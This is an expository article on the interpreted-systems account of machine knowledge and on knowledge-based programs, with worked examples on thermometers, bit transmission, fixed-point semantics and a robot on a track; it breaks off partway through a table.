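# Knowledge-based programs and the interpreted-systems account of machine knowledge

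## What it means for a machine to know something

The interpreted-systems account of knowledge is a mathematical framework for stating what a machine knows. Computer scientists developed it in the 1980s, chiefly to reason about networks of processors that exchange messages, but it applies equally well to a robot, a thermostat or a poker player. Under this account, a machine knows a fact if the fact holds in every possible history of the system that is consistent with the machine's present state. This definition does not require the machine to be conscious, to understand the fact or to store any sentence in memory. The account also underlies knowledge-based programs, whose instructions depend on what the machine knows, and is one candidate for specifying controllers produced by training rather than written by hand.

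Engineers talked about machines knowing things well before they had a theory of it. In *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*, first presented in 1984 and published in full in 1990, Halpern and Moses cite the standard argument for a simple message protocol: once the sender receives the acknowledgment, it knows that the packet has arrived, so it can discard the packet and send the next one. Formal proofs about such protocols avoided the word "know" and used combinatorial arguments that were hard to follow and obscured this intuition. Halpern and Moses wanted to define "know" precisely enough to use it in the proofs.

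### States, runs and points

The account divides the world into agents and an environment. An agent is anything whose knowledge we want to analyze, such as a processor, sensor, robot or person. The environment is everything else that matters to the analysis. At each moment, every agent has a local state, which consists of everything available to it at that moment, such as its sensor reading, memory and clock. The environment also has a state. With n agents, a global state is the list (sₑ, s₁, …, sₙ), where sₑ is the environment's state and sᵢ is agent i's local state.

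A run is a complete history of the system, represented as a function r that assigns a global state r(m) to each time m = 0, 1, 2, and so on. An external clock measures the times, and an agent has access to that clock only if its local state includes the time. A point (r, m) is a run together with a time, and rᵢ(m) is agent i's local state at that point.

In this framework, a system is a non-empty set of runs. The set captures how the system's parts behave. For example, if messages can get lost, the set contains runs in which they do. If two clocks never drift more than a second apart, they stay within a second of each other in every run. An interpreted system adds a rule, π, that determines which basic facts ("the temperature is 3", "the message has arrived") are true at each point.

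Knowledge now takes one line to define. Two points are indistinguishable to agent i if the agent has the same local state at both. Write Kᵢp for "agent i knows p". Then:

**Kᵢp is true at the point (r, m) if and only if p is true at every point (r′, m′) of the system for which r′ᵢ(m′) = rᵢ(m).**

The condition covers points in other runs and at other times, as well as the present moment of the actual run. The known fact may itself be about knowledge, so the definition also gives a meaning to K₁K₂p, "agent 1 knows that agent 2 knows p". An agent's local state and the set of runs that make up the system together determine what the agent knows, and either can change while the other stays the same.

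### A thermometer

In a simple example, a thermometer measures the temperature of a room. The true temperature and the reading are always whole numbers of degrees, and they differ by at most 1. The thermometer is the only agent. Its local state is the current reading, and the environment's state is the true temperature. A global state is a pair (temperature, reading), such as (4, 3). The pair (5, 3) never occurs because the reading would be off by 2 degrees. The system contains every run that stays within this error limit.

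Suppose the thermometer reads 3. The points with that local state have a temperature of 2, 3 or 4. "The temperature is at most 4" is true at all of them, so the thermometer knows it. "The temperature is at most 3" is false where the temperature is 4, so the thermometer does not know it, even when the temperature is 2 and the statement is true.

Now suppose we remove every run in which the temperature ever rises above 3 degrees. The thermometer still has the same sensor, the same error and the same reading of 3. But the system no longer contains any point where the temperature is 4, so a reading of 3 is compatible only with temperatures of 2 and 3, and the thermometer knows that the temperature is at most 3. It gained this knowledge because of a limit on what can happen in the room, which might be due to the climate or to a heater that always cuts out in time.

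The other way to gain knowledge is to enlarge the local state. In this example, the hot runs are restored, and the temperature changes by at most 1 degree a step. If the local state holds only the current reading, this limit makes no difference, since temperatures of 2, 3 and 4 all still occur with a reading of 3. But if the thermometer also stores its previous reading, and that reading was 1, then the temperature one step ago was 0, 1 or 2 and cannot now exceed 3. The current reading rules out everything below 2, so the stored reading lets the thermometer narrow the temperature to 2 or 3, the same two values as before. The thermometer also knows that the earlier temperature was 1 or 2, which it could not tell from the earlier reading alone, because a temperature of 0 could not have risen to 2 in one step.

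### The properties of knowledge

Having the same local state is an equivalence relation on the points of a system. It divides them into cells, one for each local state the agent can be in, and the agent knows whatever is true at every point in the cell containing the actual point. The logical properties of the knowledge operator K follow from this definition.

An agent knows a fact only if it holds at every point in the agent's cell. The actual point is in that cell, so anything the agent knows is true. Philosophers customarily use this property to distinguish knowledge from belief, which may be false.

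An agent also knows what it knows and what it does not know. If p holds throughout a cell, then Kp holds at every point of the cell, and so KKp does too. If p fails somewhere in the cell, then Kp is false at every point, so the agent knows that it does not know p. When the thermometer reads 3 and has no other information, it knows that it does not know whether the temperature is exactly 3.

Finally, an agent knows all the logical consequences of what it knows. If p and "if p then q" both hold throughout the cell, so does q. The agent also knows every fact that is true at all points of the system. Together, these properties make up the modal logic S5, which Halpern and Moses derive from the equivalence relation alone. Knowing every consequence is the least realistic of them, and it becomes a real objection to the account once a system has to compute with what it knows.

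These properties hold however little information the local state carries. If a thermometer is broken and its display always shows 0, all points fall into one cell, but the device still knows every fact that is true at all points. In the system without the hot runs, it knows that the temperature is at most 3. Halpern and Moses remark that processors that cannot tell any two points apart still have "quite a bit of knowledge".

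The guarantee that whatever is known is true covers only the runs included in the system, and no theorem of S5 protects against leaving out a run that can occur. If an analyst leaves out the hot runs and the room then reaches 4 degrees, the statement "the thermometer knows that the temperature is at most 3" is true in the model but false of the actual room.

### Time and memory

The thermometer's reading does not determine the time. A reading of 3 can occur at time 2 in one run and at time 700 in another, and both points fall into the same cell. A system is synchronous if every agent's local state determines the time; in symbols, whenever rᵢ(m) = r′ᵢ(m′), the times m and m′ are equal. Adding a clock to each local state makes a system synchronous.

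A clock can help a thermometer know the temperature as well as the time. Suppose that every run starts at 0 degrees and that the temperature changes by at most 1 degree per step, so it cannot be above 2 at time 2. If the thermometer reads 3 at that time, the reading alone leaves 2, 3 and 4 as possible temperatures. A thermometer that also has a clock knows that the temperature is exactly 2.

An agent has perfect recall if its local state retains everything it has observed. Formally, whenever the agent has the same local state at two points, it must have passed through the same sequence of local states in the run up to each point, ignoring immediate repetitions. The thermometer that stores one previous reading does not have perfect recall, because the readings −1, 1, 3 and the readings 2, 1, 3 leave it in the same final state, although it passed through different states on the way.

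The first reading, which the thermometer has forgotten, can help determine the present temperature. If that reading was −1, the temperature was at most 0 then, at most 1 a step later, and is at most 2 now. A thermometer that remembered all three readings would know that the temperature is exactly 2, while the one with the shorter memory cannot rule out 3. If the first reading was 2, remembering it adds nothing about the present temperature.

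Synchrony and perfect recall are independent properties. A thermometer that stores only the time and the current reading is synchronous but lacks perfect recall. One that keeps a log and adds an entry only when the reading changes has perfect recall but is not synchronous, because its log doesn't show how long the latest reading has lasted.

An agent with perfect recall keeps its knowledge of facts that stay true once they have become true, but it stops knowing a fact that becomes false. Halpern and Moses give the example of a processor that knows at three o'clock that it is three o'clock. At four it no longer knows that it is three o'clock, because that is now false, but it does know that it knew this an hour before. Similarly, an agent that knows it is ignorant of something loses that knowledge when it learns the answer.

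Fagin, Halpern and Vardi point out in their 1986 conference paper *What Can Machines Know?* that an agent with perfect recall, meaning one that never forgets, needs unbounded memory in general, though bounded memory is enough for a short interaction. They treat the finite-state machine as the standard example of a machine that forgets. Perfect recall is still a useful idealisation, especially for proving that something cannot be done. If a processor cannot act correctly even with its complete history available, it cannot do so with a smaller memory.

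### Common knowledge

A stronger notion, common knowledge, applies to groups of agents. A fact is common knowledge in a group if everyone in the group knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. Halpern and Moses also give a test in terms of paths. Two points are linked if some member of the group has the same local state at both, and p is common knowledge at a point if p holds at every point that a finite chain of links can reach. If a second thermometer of the same kind is in the room, with no limit on the temperature, and both show 3, each knows that the temperature is at most 4. But at 4 degrees the other thermometer might show 5, a reading that leaves 6 possible, and every further link adds 2 degrees. "The temperature is at most 100" holds under 49 layers of "everyone knows" but fails at the fiftieth, so it is not common knowledge. Halpern and Moses prove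 that when message delivery is not guaranteed, a fact can become common knowledge only if it would have done so with no messages delivered. Their illustration is a pair of generals who will attack only if each is sure that the other will attack at the same moment, and whose messenger the enemy may capture. A simultaneous attack requires common knowledge of the attack, so the generals never attack, even if every message gets through.

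### Knowledge without stored sentences

The definition adapts a philosophical idea from the Finnish logician Jaakko Hintikka, who founded formal epistemic logic (the logic of knowledge). In his analysis, someone knows something if it holds in every possible world consistent with their information. Halpern and Moses credit him with the idea and use the points of a distributed system as the worlds. A processor at one point regards another as possible if it has the same "view" at both. The view may be the processor's local state, its complete history or just the position of its program counter, depending on the application. Halpern and Moses say that Cynthia Dwork and Stan Rosenschein independently first suggested particular versions of this approach to them.

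Rosenschein came to the idea from robotics. *Formal Theories Of Knowledge In AI and Robotics* (Rosenschein, 1985) presents the situated-automata approach, which treats knowledge as a relation between the state of a machine and the state of its environment over time. The designer uses logic to describe this relation, but the machine need not contain sentences of that logic. Rosenschein contrasted this approach with the prevailing view in artificial intelligence, which he called very limited. On that view, a machine knows a fact if its state encodes the fact as a sentence in some formal language, or if its rules of inference can derive such a sentence from others.

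On this view, when the thermometer shows 3, it knows that the temperature is at most 4, because it never shows 3 in a hotter room. It stores only the number, with no sentence "the temperature is at most 4" and no procedure for deriving one. Rosenschein and Kaelbling (1986), in *The synthesis of digital machines with provable epistemic properties*, showed that knowledge in this sense can satisfy all of S5 even when the machine stores no formulas as data structures. They also applied the analysis to hardware, treating the components of a digital machine as agents and tracing the flow of information among them from gates and delays upwards.

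They preferred this approach because a robot that must respond in real time often can't derive its beliefs from a database of premises, and keep that database up to date, fast enough. Rosenschein and Kaelbling (1990), in *The Synthesis of Intelligent Real-Time Systems*, describe a tool that does the logical reasoning in advance. The designer describes the environment and the conditions to track, and a compiler turns the description into a circuit that the robot runs, which updates its state in constant time at every tick.

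The same report describes an attempt to let the correlation between machine and environment be merely probable. Under the strict definition, if one component of a machine knows a basic fact about the environment, the whole machine knows it too, because adding to a local state can only remove points from a cell. With high probability in place of certainty, this no longer holds, because a condition may be very likely given the state of one component and very unlikely given the states of the others. A designer therefore cannot assume that components keep their guarantees when combined. Rosenschein and Michal Irani, a visiting student, responded by having the designer state bounds on such probabilities that hold even with only partial information about the machine's state.

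Knowledge in this sense is therefore ascribed to the machine from outside, by someone reasoning about the system. Fagin and colleagues say that a process cannot answer questions based on such knowledge, since the notion is a tool for the system's designer. Once the runs and local states are fixed, whether an agent knows p is a mathematical fact, so the ascription is not arbitrary. Judgement is needed earlier, to decide what counts as part of the local state and which runs can occur. Halpern and Moses deny that there is a single correct answer to what it means for a processor to know something. They allow that for some purposes it is better to say that a processor knows only what is in its database, or only what it has the computing power to work out.

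### Which states of knowledge can occur

S5 limits what agents can know together, but a combination that satisfies its rules may still be impossible for a given kind of machine. The title of the 1986 paper refers to this question of what machines can know. Fagin and colleagues consider a case that S5 allows, involving two robots, Alice and Bob, and a fact p about their surroundings. Alice does not know whether p is true, but she knows that either p is true and Bob knows it, or p is false and Bob does not know that it is false.

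But suppose the robots first observe their surroundings, then only talk to each other, honestly, and never forget anything. If p were false, neither would know that it was false. Bob could then tell Alice "I don't know p", and she would conclude that p is false. But two robots with no information about p cannot discover that it is false just by talking. So p must be true whenever Alice has the information described. She therefore knows p, and the supposed state of knowledge is impossible.

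Now let p be "the line between us is working". Alice sends Bob a greeting, and it arrives, so Bob knows that the line works. Alice cannot tell whether her greeting got through, but she knows that either the line works and Bob knows it, or the line is dead and Bob cannot tell whether it is dead or Alice has sent nothing. The earlier argument ruled out this state. It fails here because it relies on the assumption that Bob can always send his reply, which he cannot do if the line is dead.

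Bob can also reach the same state by forgetting, if he once knew that p was false and lost the information. Fagin and colleagues prove theorems about these cases. If agents never forget, their initial states depend on what they observe of the environment, and the environment does not influence how the system changes afterwards, then S5 is incomplete and knowledge obeys further axioms. If agents can forget, or the environment can affect the system's transitions, S5 is complete again. Most real machines have bounded memory and operate in a world that can cut their communications, so they can be in states of knowledge that an idealised machine cannot reach.

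## How a program with knowledge tests gets its meaning

The thermometer in the earlier examples only measures the room. The analyst fixes the set of runs in advance, and that set determines what the thermometer knows. If we connect the thermometer to a heater, its actions help determine how hot the room can get, and so they affect what it knows when it reads 3. If its actions also depend on what it knows, its knowledge and behavior depend on each other.

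A knowledge-based program contains tests such as "if you know that the temperature is at most 3". We need the set of runs to evaluate such a test, but we need the results of the tests to work out which runs occur. Halpern and Fagin introduced knowledge-based protocols, in which an agent's actions may depend explicitly on its knowledge, in a 1985 conference paper that they published in full in 1989. Fagin, Halpern, Moses and Vardi developed the idea into programs with explicit knowledge tests and gave a precise account of the setting in which they run, in a 1995 book and in *Knowledge-based programs* (1997).

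### Protocols and contexts

A protocol for an agent is a function that assigns to each of the agent's local states a non-empty set of actions it may take there. If every set contains a single action, the protocol is deterministic. Any such function counts, even one no computer can calculate. But this set can depend only on the local state, so an agent has the same options at any two points it cannot tell apart. A joint protocol consists of one protocol for each agent.

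The standard example is the bit-transmission problem. A sender S has one bit and must get it to a receiver R over a line that may lose messages in either direction. Time passes in rounds, with round m running from time m − 1 to time m. In the usual solution, S sends the bit in every round until an acknowledgment arrives, and R sends an acknowledgment in every round after the one in which it receives the bit. Halpern and Moses (2003), in *Using Counterfactuals in Knowledge-Based Programming*, give the sender a local state containing the time, the bit, and whether an acknowledgment has arrived. The receiver's local state contains the time and, once it has received the bit, the bit's value.

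This joint protocol does not settle what happens, because it leaves open which messages the line loses. The context supplies the missing information. It has four parts, written γ = (Pₑ, G₀, τ, Ψ):

- Pₑ is the environment's protocol, which assigns to each state of the environment the actions that the environment may take. On an unreliable line, the environment chooses in every round which messages to deliver.
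- G₀ is the set of initial global states. Here there are two, one for each value of the bit, and in both of them nobody has received anything.
- τ is the transition function. It determines how the global state changes when the agents and the environment each take an action. If S sends the bit and the environment delivers it, the bit enters R's local state.
- Ψ is the set of admissible runs. It expresses constraints on whole histories, such as "a message that an agent sends infinitely often eventually arrives". The environment can lose any particular message without violating this condition, so no rule about single rounds could express it.

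A run is consistent with a joint protocol P in the context γ if it starts in a state from G₀, each of its steps results from actions that P and Pₑ allow, and it belongs to Ψ. Sys(P, γ) is the set of all such runs. A protocol and a context thus determine exactly one system, provided Ψ does not exclude every run.

In one run of the bit-transmission system, the bit is 0, the receiver R receives it in round 2, and the sender S receives an acknowledgment in round 3. The sender's local states are (0, 0, –), (1, 0, –), (2, 0, –) and (3, 0, ack), where the dash means that no acknowledgment has arrived. The receiver's are (0, –), (1, –), (2, 0) and (3, 0). The system also contains runs with every other admissible pattern of losses. If Ψ contains all runs, the system includes a run in which nothing ever arrives.

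### Standard programs

A program is a piece of text, whereas a protocol is a function. In the simple programming language that Fagin and his co-authors use, a program is a list of clauses of the form "if this test is true, take this action", which the agent applies repeatedly. If several tests are true, the agent may take any of the corresponding actions, and if none is true, it does nothing. The language has no loops, but a program can achieve the same effect by using a program counter in the local state.

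In a standard program, the truth of every test depends only on the agent's local state. The sender's usual behavior is a standard program:

**If an acknowledgment has arrived, do nothing; otherwise send the bit.**

We can derive a protocol from this text by evaluating the test in each local state, without knowing what happens in any other run. In (2, 0, –) the sender sends the bit, and in (3, 0, ack) it does nothing. The text determines a protocol, and the protocol and the context determine a system, so a standard program has exactly one system in a given context.

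### Tests that depend on the whole system

A knowledge-based program may also contain knowledge tests. A knowledge test for agent i is a formula Kᵢp, or several such formulas joined by "and", "or" and "not". The fact p can concern another agent's knowledge, or the future. The sender's acknowledgment test was only a means of finding out whether the bit had reached R, so we can replace it:

**If K_S(R has received the bit), do nothing; otherwise send the bit.**

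The sender cannot directly test whether R has received the bit, because that is a fact about R's local state. It can act on whether it knows that R has received the bit, but we can no longer derive a protocol by looking at local states one at a time.

Halpern gives an example of this difficulty in *A Note on Knowledge-Based Programs and Specifications*. A single agent runs the program "if K(x = 0), add 1 to y" forever. Its local state is the value of y, which starts at 0. The value of x belongs to the environment and never changes. Suppose that x can start as any natural number. When y is 0, the agent cannot rule out x = 7, so the test fails and y stays at 0 forever, even in the run where x is 0. Now suppose that x is 0 in the only initial state. The agent starts in the same local state, y = 0, but x is now 0 at every point of the system, so the test passes and y grows by 1 at every step.

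In Halpern's example the two systems belong to different contexts, but a knowledge test can also give different results in the same local state under two protocols in one context. Suppose the line delivers every message, and each message spends exactly five rounds in transit. The sender is in the local state (5, 0, –) at time 5 under both of the following protocols. If its protocol is to send the bit in round 1, the bit has arrived by time 5 in every run, so the sender knows that R has received it. If its protocol is never to send anything, R has not received the bit and the test fails. What the sender should do at time 5 therefore depends on what its protocol prescribes at other times.

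For this reason, as Halpern points out, it makes no sense to ask whether a single run is consistent with a knowledge-based program. Suppose a log shows that the sender sent the bit five times and then stopped without having received an acknowledgment. On the five-round line, the program requires this. On a line that can lose messages, stopping is a mistake even if all five messages arrived, because the sender would have been in the same local state if the line had lost them all. Whether the sender followed the program therefore depends on which other runs are possible.

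### The fixed-point equation

The way out is to begin with a guess at the whole system and then check it. Let Pg be a joint knowledge-based program and γ a context, and keep the rule π for the truth of basic facts fixed throughout. The check has five steps:

1. Take a candidate interpreted system I.
2. Evaluate the knowledge tests in I. The test Kᵢp passes in a local state if p is true at every point of I where agent i has that local state.
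3. Read off the actions that Pg prescribes in each local state, given these results. This gives a protocol, Prot(Pg, I).
4. Generate the system of this protocol in the context, Sys(Prot(Pg, I), γ).
5. Compare that system with I.

If the two are the same, the system I represents the program Pg in the context γ. As an equation:

**I = Sys(Prot(Pg, I), γ)**

In such a system, the agents act on what they know, and what they know is correct given that they act in this way.

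The unknown I appears on both sides of the equation, but *Synthesis from Knowledge-Based Specifications* (2013) rightly calls the definition circular only in appearance, and "not viciously so". Every step of the check is well defined for any candidate system. The equation is a condition that a system may or may not meet, much as x = 6 − x is a condition that only the number 3 meets. Fagin and colleagues show that a knowledge-based program may have no system, one system or many, just as x = x + 1 has no solution and x = x² has two.

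*Knowledge-Based Synthesis of Distributed Systems Using Event Structures* (2009) puts this another way, associating with each knowledge-based program a function from systems to systems. The function takes a system I to the system that results when the agents act on the knowledge they have in I. The program's meaning is the set of the function's fixed points, the systems it leaves unchanged. In the special case of a standard program, the tests have the same results whichever system we choose as I, so the function always returns the same system, which is its only fixed point.

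The five-round line illustrates the check. The sender runs the program with the test K_S(R has received the bit), and the receiver sends an acknowledgment once it has the bit.

The first candidate is the system in which the sender never sends. R never receives the bit, so the test fails in every local state that occurs, and the program prescribes sending in all of them. In local states with an acknowledgment, the test passes trivially, because it is a condition on every point with that local state and this candidate has no such points. The derived protocol is therefore to send until an acknowledgment arrives. Under this protocol, the message from round 1 arrives at the end of round 5, R replies in round 6, and the reply arrives at the end of round 10. The sender sends ten messages in the resulting system but none in the candidate, so the candidate fails.

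The next candidate is this ten-message system. R has the bit from time 5 onwards in all its runs, and the sender has a clock, so the test passes from time 5. The derived protocol therefore sends only in rounds 1 to 5. The candidate fails again because its sender continues for five more rounds.

With the five-message system as the candidate, R still has the bit from time 5 onwards, because it needed only the message from round 1. The test fails at times 0 to 4 and passes afterwards, so the derived protocol again sends in rounds 1 to 5. This protocol generates the same five-message system, which therefore represents the program. Using each result as the next candidate led to a solution here, but this method isn't guaranteed to work in general.

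*Interpreting Knowledge-based Programs (Extended Version with Proofs)* (2023) attributes the difficulty of knowledge-based programs to the mutual dependency between the tests and the reachable states. This difficulty is mild in the bit-transmission problem, which the paper counts among the many cases where an analyst can compute the reachable states without considering that the tests are about knowledge.

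### Three programs for sending a bit

The sender's program can be made more abstract still. S sends the bit so that R will know its value, and receiving a message is only one way for R to learn it. Write K_R(bit) for "R knows that the bit is 0, or R knows that the bit is 1". The sender's program then becomes:

**If K_S K_R(bit), do nothing; otherwise send the bit.**

We can call the sender's three programs the acknowledgment program, the receipt program and the value program, after what they test. The table compares how many times S sends the bit under each, assuming that S has a clock and that R acknowledges the bit in every round after receiving it.

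| Context | Acknowledgment program | Receipt program | Value program |
|---|---|---|---|
| The line may lose any message | until an acknowledgment arrives | until an acknowledgment arrives | until an acknowledgment arrives |
| Every message arrives in the round in which it is sent | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Every message takes exactly five rounds | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| The line may lose any message, but it is common knowledge that the bit is 1 | until an acknowledgment arrives | until an acknowledgment arrives | 0 |

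On the unreliable line, the three programs behave the same way. Until an acknowledgment arrives, the sender's state is consistent with the line having lost every message so far, so both knowledge tests fail. Once an acknowledgment arrives, both tests pass, because R sends acknowledgments only after receiving the bit.

That last step relies on R's protocol. If R sometimes sent an acknowledgment without having received the bit, receiving an acknowledgment would no longer give S this knowledge. Knowledge is defined relative to the system that the joint protocol generates, so an agent knows everything that is true throughout that system. In particular, as Halpern and Moses note, each agent knows the properties of the protocol that all the agents are following.

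When delivery is reliable, the acknowledgment program wastes messages. On the five-round line, the sender sends the bit in each of the ten rounds it takes for the bit to arrive and the acknowledgment to return. Under the receipt program, it stops after five rounds because it then knows that its first message has arrived. The receipt program's text is the same in every row of the table. To get these savings with standard programs, a designer would have to write a new one for each kind of line.

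The savings also depend on the sender's clock. If the sender's local state contained only the bit and whether an acknowledgment had arrived, it would be the same at time 5 as at time 0, when R did not have the bit. The receipt test would therefore fail until the acknowledgment came, and the sender would still send ten messages on the five-round line.

Five messages are still more than necessary if the line never loses any, since one is enough. But the obvious test for sending only one, whether S knows that R will eventually receive the bit, gives a program that no protocol can implement.

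In the last row of the table, everybody knows from the start that the bit is 1. The value program then needs no messages, because its test passes at time 0. Under the receipt program, the sender still has to get a message through, although R learns nothing from it.

We can rewrite the receiver's program in the same way, so that R sends acknowledgments only while it does not know that S has received one. On the unreliable line it never knows this, because silence from S might mean that S has stopped or that the line has lost S's messages, so R continues forever. If messages arrive within the round, R sends one acknowledgment, and on the five-round line it sends five. We can instead have R send acknowledgments only while it knows the bit but does not know that S knows this. If S and R both have clocks, R then sends no acknowledgments on either of the reliable lines, since S knows when the bit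 arrives without hearing from R.

### Implementations

No machine can run a knowledge-based program directly, because the machine has access only to its local state and the tests depend on the whole system. To get something that runs, we need a protocol, or a standard program that describes one. A protocol P implements the knowledge-based program Pg in the context γ if

**P = Prot(Pg, Sys(P, γ)).**

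A protocol P implements a knowledge-based program Pg if we get P back when we generate all the runs of P and evaluate Pg's knowledge tests in the resulting system. If P implements Pg, then the system of P represents Pg. Conversely, if a system I represents Pg, then the protocol Prot(Pg, I) implements Pg.

On the unreliable line, the acknowledgment program implements both the receipt program and the value program. The sender only checks for an acknowledgment in its own run, but the result always matches that of the knowledge tests, which are defined over all possible runs. On the five-round line, the acknowledgment program implements neither, because the sender continues after both tests have passed.

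The equation for implementation requires the two protocols to agree in every local state, including those that never occur. For example, a sender on the five-round line might follow a protocol that sends the bit in rounds 1 to 5, whatever else its local state contains. This protocol would send the bit in the local state (3, 0, ack), but that state never occurs because no acknowledgment can arrive by time 3. The knowledge test therefore passes there trivially, and the derived protocol does nothing. Because the two protocols differ in this state, the sender does not implement the receipt program under the strict definition, although it behaves correctly in every run.

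Halpern and Moses therefore define a weaker notion of implementation. A protocol P de facto implements Pg if P and the derived protocol Prot(Pg, Sys(P, γ)) generate the same system and prescribe the same actions in every local state that occurs in it. They suggest this is enough for most purposes, since only the runs matter.

They also prove that if P de facto implements Pg, then the derived protocol, P′, implements Pg in the strict sense. Because P de facto implements Pg, P and P′ generate the same system, so the knowledge tests have the same results under both protocols. Those results gave P′ when we evaluated the tests in the system of P, so they give P′ again in its own system, and P′ meets the strict equation. To get a strict implementation in the example, we only have to change what the sender does in impossible states such as (3, 0, ack).

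### Correctness

Many program specifications are properties of single runs, such as "R eventually receives the bit, and S eventually stops sending it". A standard program satisfies such a specification in a context if every run of its system has the property. On an unreliable line, the acknowledgment program doesn't satisfy the example specification if Ψ contains all runs, because the line might lose every message. The program satisfies it if Ψ contains only runs in which every message that an agent sends infinitely often eventually arrives.

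A knowledge-based program satisfies a specification in a context if every system that represents the program in that context satisfies the specification. A designer can therefore prove the program correct once and apply the result to each protocol that implements it. But if no system represents the program, it trivially satisfies every specification, so the correctness proof is useful only together with a proof that an implementation exists.

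Other specifications concern the system as a whole. Halpern's example is a database that should answer a query with "Yes" if it knows the statement is true, "No" if it knows the statement is false, and "I don't know" otherwise. We cannot tell from a single run whether the database meets this requirement, since its knowledge depends on the other runs. Halpern calls such a requirement a knowledge-based specification. In his terms, a standard program specifies a set of runs, while a knowledge-based program specifies a set of systems.

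A designer who learns more about the setting can narrow the context by removing some initial states or admissible runs. The system of a standard program can then only lose runs, so any property that held in all its runs still holds. The system of a knowledge-based program can also gain runs. In Halpern's example with x and y, y never reaches 1 as long as x can start as any number. If we narrow the context so that x must start at 0, the agent knows that x is 0, and y reaches 1 after one step. This run was not in the old system, and the program no longer satisfies the specification "y is never 1".

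Sanders had pointed out this behavior and found it counterintuitive. Halpern replied in his note that it is a useful feature, and the bit-transmission problem supports his view. On an unreliable line, restricted to fair runs, the value program satisfies the specification that R eventually receives the bit. If we narrow the context so that everyone knows that the bit is 1, the sender sends nothing and the program violates that specification, but R already knows the bit, so there is no reason to send it.

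Standard programs have the same problem once the specification mentions knowledge. For example, a specification might require S to stop sending when it knows that R knows the bit. The acknowledgment program meets this requirement on the unreliable line when the bit could be 0 or 1. But when everyone knows that the bit is 1, S knows from the start that R knows the bit, and the program still makes S send until an acknowledgment arrives.

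## Programs with several implementations, or none

In every context in the bit-transmission table, the receipt program and the value program each have exactly one system. The fixed-point equation does not guarantee this. A knowledge-based program can have no system in a given context, or it can have several, and the agents may achieve their goal in one but not in another.

### Setting a bit

Consider an agent with one bit, which starts at 0. In each round the agent either sets the bit to 1 or does nothing, and nothing else can change the bit. Its local state is the value of the bit, so it has no clock. Fagin, Halpern and colleagues (1995), in *Reasoning about Knowledge*, give this agent the following program:

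**If K(the bit will eventually be 1), set the bit to 1.**

The agent's local state stays the same until it sets the bit. If the test passes at time 5 while the bit is still 0, it also passes at time 0, because the agent is in the same local state at both times. An agent that follows the program therefore has only two possible runs, an active run in which it sets the bit in round 1 and an idle run in which it never does.

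If the candidate system contains only the active run, "the bit will eventually be 1" is true at every point, so the test passes and the agent sets the bit. This generates the active run again, so the candidate represents the program. If the candidate contains only the idle run, the statement is false at every point, so the test fails and the agent does nothing. This generates the idle run again, so this candidate also represents the program.

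A candidate that contains both runs fails. The agent has the same local state at time 0 in both runs, and the bit never becomes 1 in the idle run, so the agent does not know that the bit will become 1. The derived protocol therefore does nothing and generates only the idle run.

The program therefore has two implementations, "set the bit at once" and "never set the bit". Fagin and colleagues suggest reading it as an instruction to act as soon as possible if you know you are going to act. An agent that acts at once and an agent that never acts both obey this instruction.

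Changing the fact in the test gives a program with no implementation:

**If K(the bit will never be 1), set the bit to 1.**

If the candidate is the idle run, where the bit is never 1, the test passes and the agent sets the bit, which generates the active run. If the candidate is the active run, the test fails at time 0 and the agent does nothing, which generates the idle run. If the candidate contains both runs, the test also fails, and only the idle run is generated. No candidate generates itself, so the program has no implementation. If x can only be 0 or 1, the "eventually" program behaves like the equation x = x, which has two solutions, and the "never" program like x = 1 − x, which has none.

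Fagin and colleagues treat the "never" program as a specification that nothing can satisfy. They describe both programs as somewhat contrived and say that such programs do not come up in common applications. But a designer could easily write one in earnest. On the line where every message takes exactly five rounds, one message is enough, so it is natural to try this program for the sender:

**If K_S(R will eventually receive the bit), do nothing; otherwise send the bit.**

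If S ever sends the bit, R is certain to receive it, and S knows this from the start because it knows its own protocol. The test then always passes, so S should never send. But if S never sends, R never receives the bit, the test fails, and S should send. The program has no implementation, for the same reason as the "never" program.

### A blind agent

All three of these tests ask about the future, and it would be convenient if a ban on such tests removed the problem. It does not. *Interpreting Knowledge-based Programs (Extended Version with Proofs)* gives an example, based on an exercise in the 1995 book, in which the tests concern only the present. A variable x can take the values 0, 1, 2 and 3, and it starts at 0. The agent can change x but cannot observe it. Its program has two clauses:

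**If K(x ≠ 1), set x to 3.**

**If K(x ≠ 3), set x to 1.**

If both tests pass, the agent may take either action. The agent observes nothing, so it has the same local state at every point of the system, and it knows a fact only if the fact holds at all of them. The test K(x ≠ 1) passes exactly when x is never 1 in any run. To evaluate the tests we therefore only need to know which values of x are reachable. The value 0 always is, and 2 never is, because no clause sets x to 2. That leaves four candidates:

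| Candidate set of reachable values | K(x ≠ 1) | K(x ≠ 3) | Values the program then reaches | Solution? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | passes | passes | 0, 1, 3 | no |
| 0, 1 | fails | passes | 0, 1 | yes |
| 0, 3 | passes | fails | 0, 3 | yes |
| 0, 1, 3 | fails | fails | 0 | no |

The program has two solutions. In one, the agent sets x to 1, which is consistent because x is never 3. In the other, it sets x to 3, and x is never 1. The program treats 1 and 3 the same way, so its text does not determine which solution is used.

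The tests depend on the future even though they do not mention it. At time 0, x is 0 in every run. But the agent has no clock and cannot distinguish the starting point from later points at which x has changed. If x becomes 1 later, the agent does not know at time 0 that x is not 1.

The same paper shows how a small change removes the ambiguity. Suppose the agent may set x to 1 whatever it knows. It may also set x to 3 if it knows that x is not 1, and to 2 if it knows that x is not 3. Since 1 is reachable, the agent does not know that x is not 1, so it never sets x to 3. It therefore knows that x is not 3 and may set x to 2. The reachable values are 0, 1 and 2, and there is no other solution. The tests still depend on which values are reachable, but 1 is now reachable whatever the tests' results, and this determines the rest.

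### A robot on a track

Programs with several implementations also arise in ordinary engineering. Fagin and colleagues take an example from work on robot motion planning by Brafman, Latombe, Moses and Shoham. A robot starts at position 0 on a track with positions 0, 1, 2 and so on. In every round the environment either moves it forward one position or leaves it where it is. The robot's only action is to halt, which takes effect at once and is permanent. The environment is fair, meaning that a robot that never halts moves forward infinitely often.

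The robot has a position sensor that is accurate to within 1. At position 4, for example, the reading may be 3, 4 or 5. The robot's local state is the current reading, without a clock or a memory. Its task is to halt at position 2, 3 or 4, which we can call the goal. This task has a safety part, that the robot never halts outside the goal, and a liveness part, that it eventually halts. The obvious program is:

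**If K(the position is 2, 3 or 4), halt.**

A reading of 3 can occur only at positions 2, 3 and 4, so it always gives the robot this knowledge. The obvious implementation, called the narrow protocol, therefore halts when the reading is 3. A second protocol, the wide protocol, halts when the reading is 3, 4 or 5. The table lists the positions at which each reading can occur under the two protocols, and whether the test passes.

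| Reading | Positions under the narrow protocol | Test | Positions under the wide protocol | Test |
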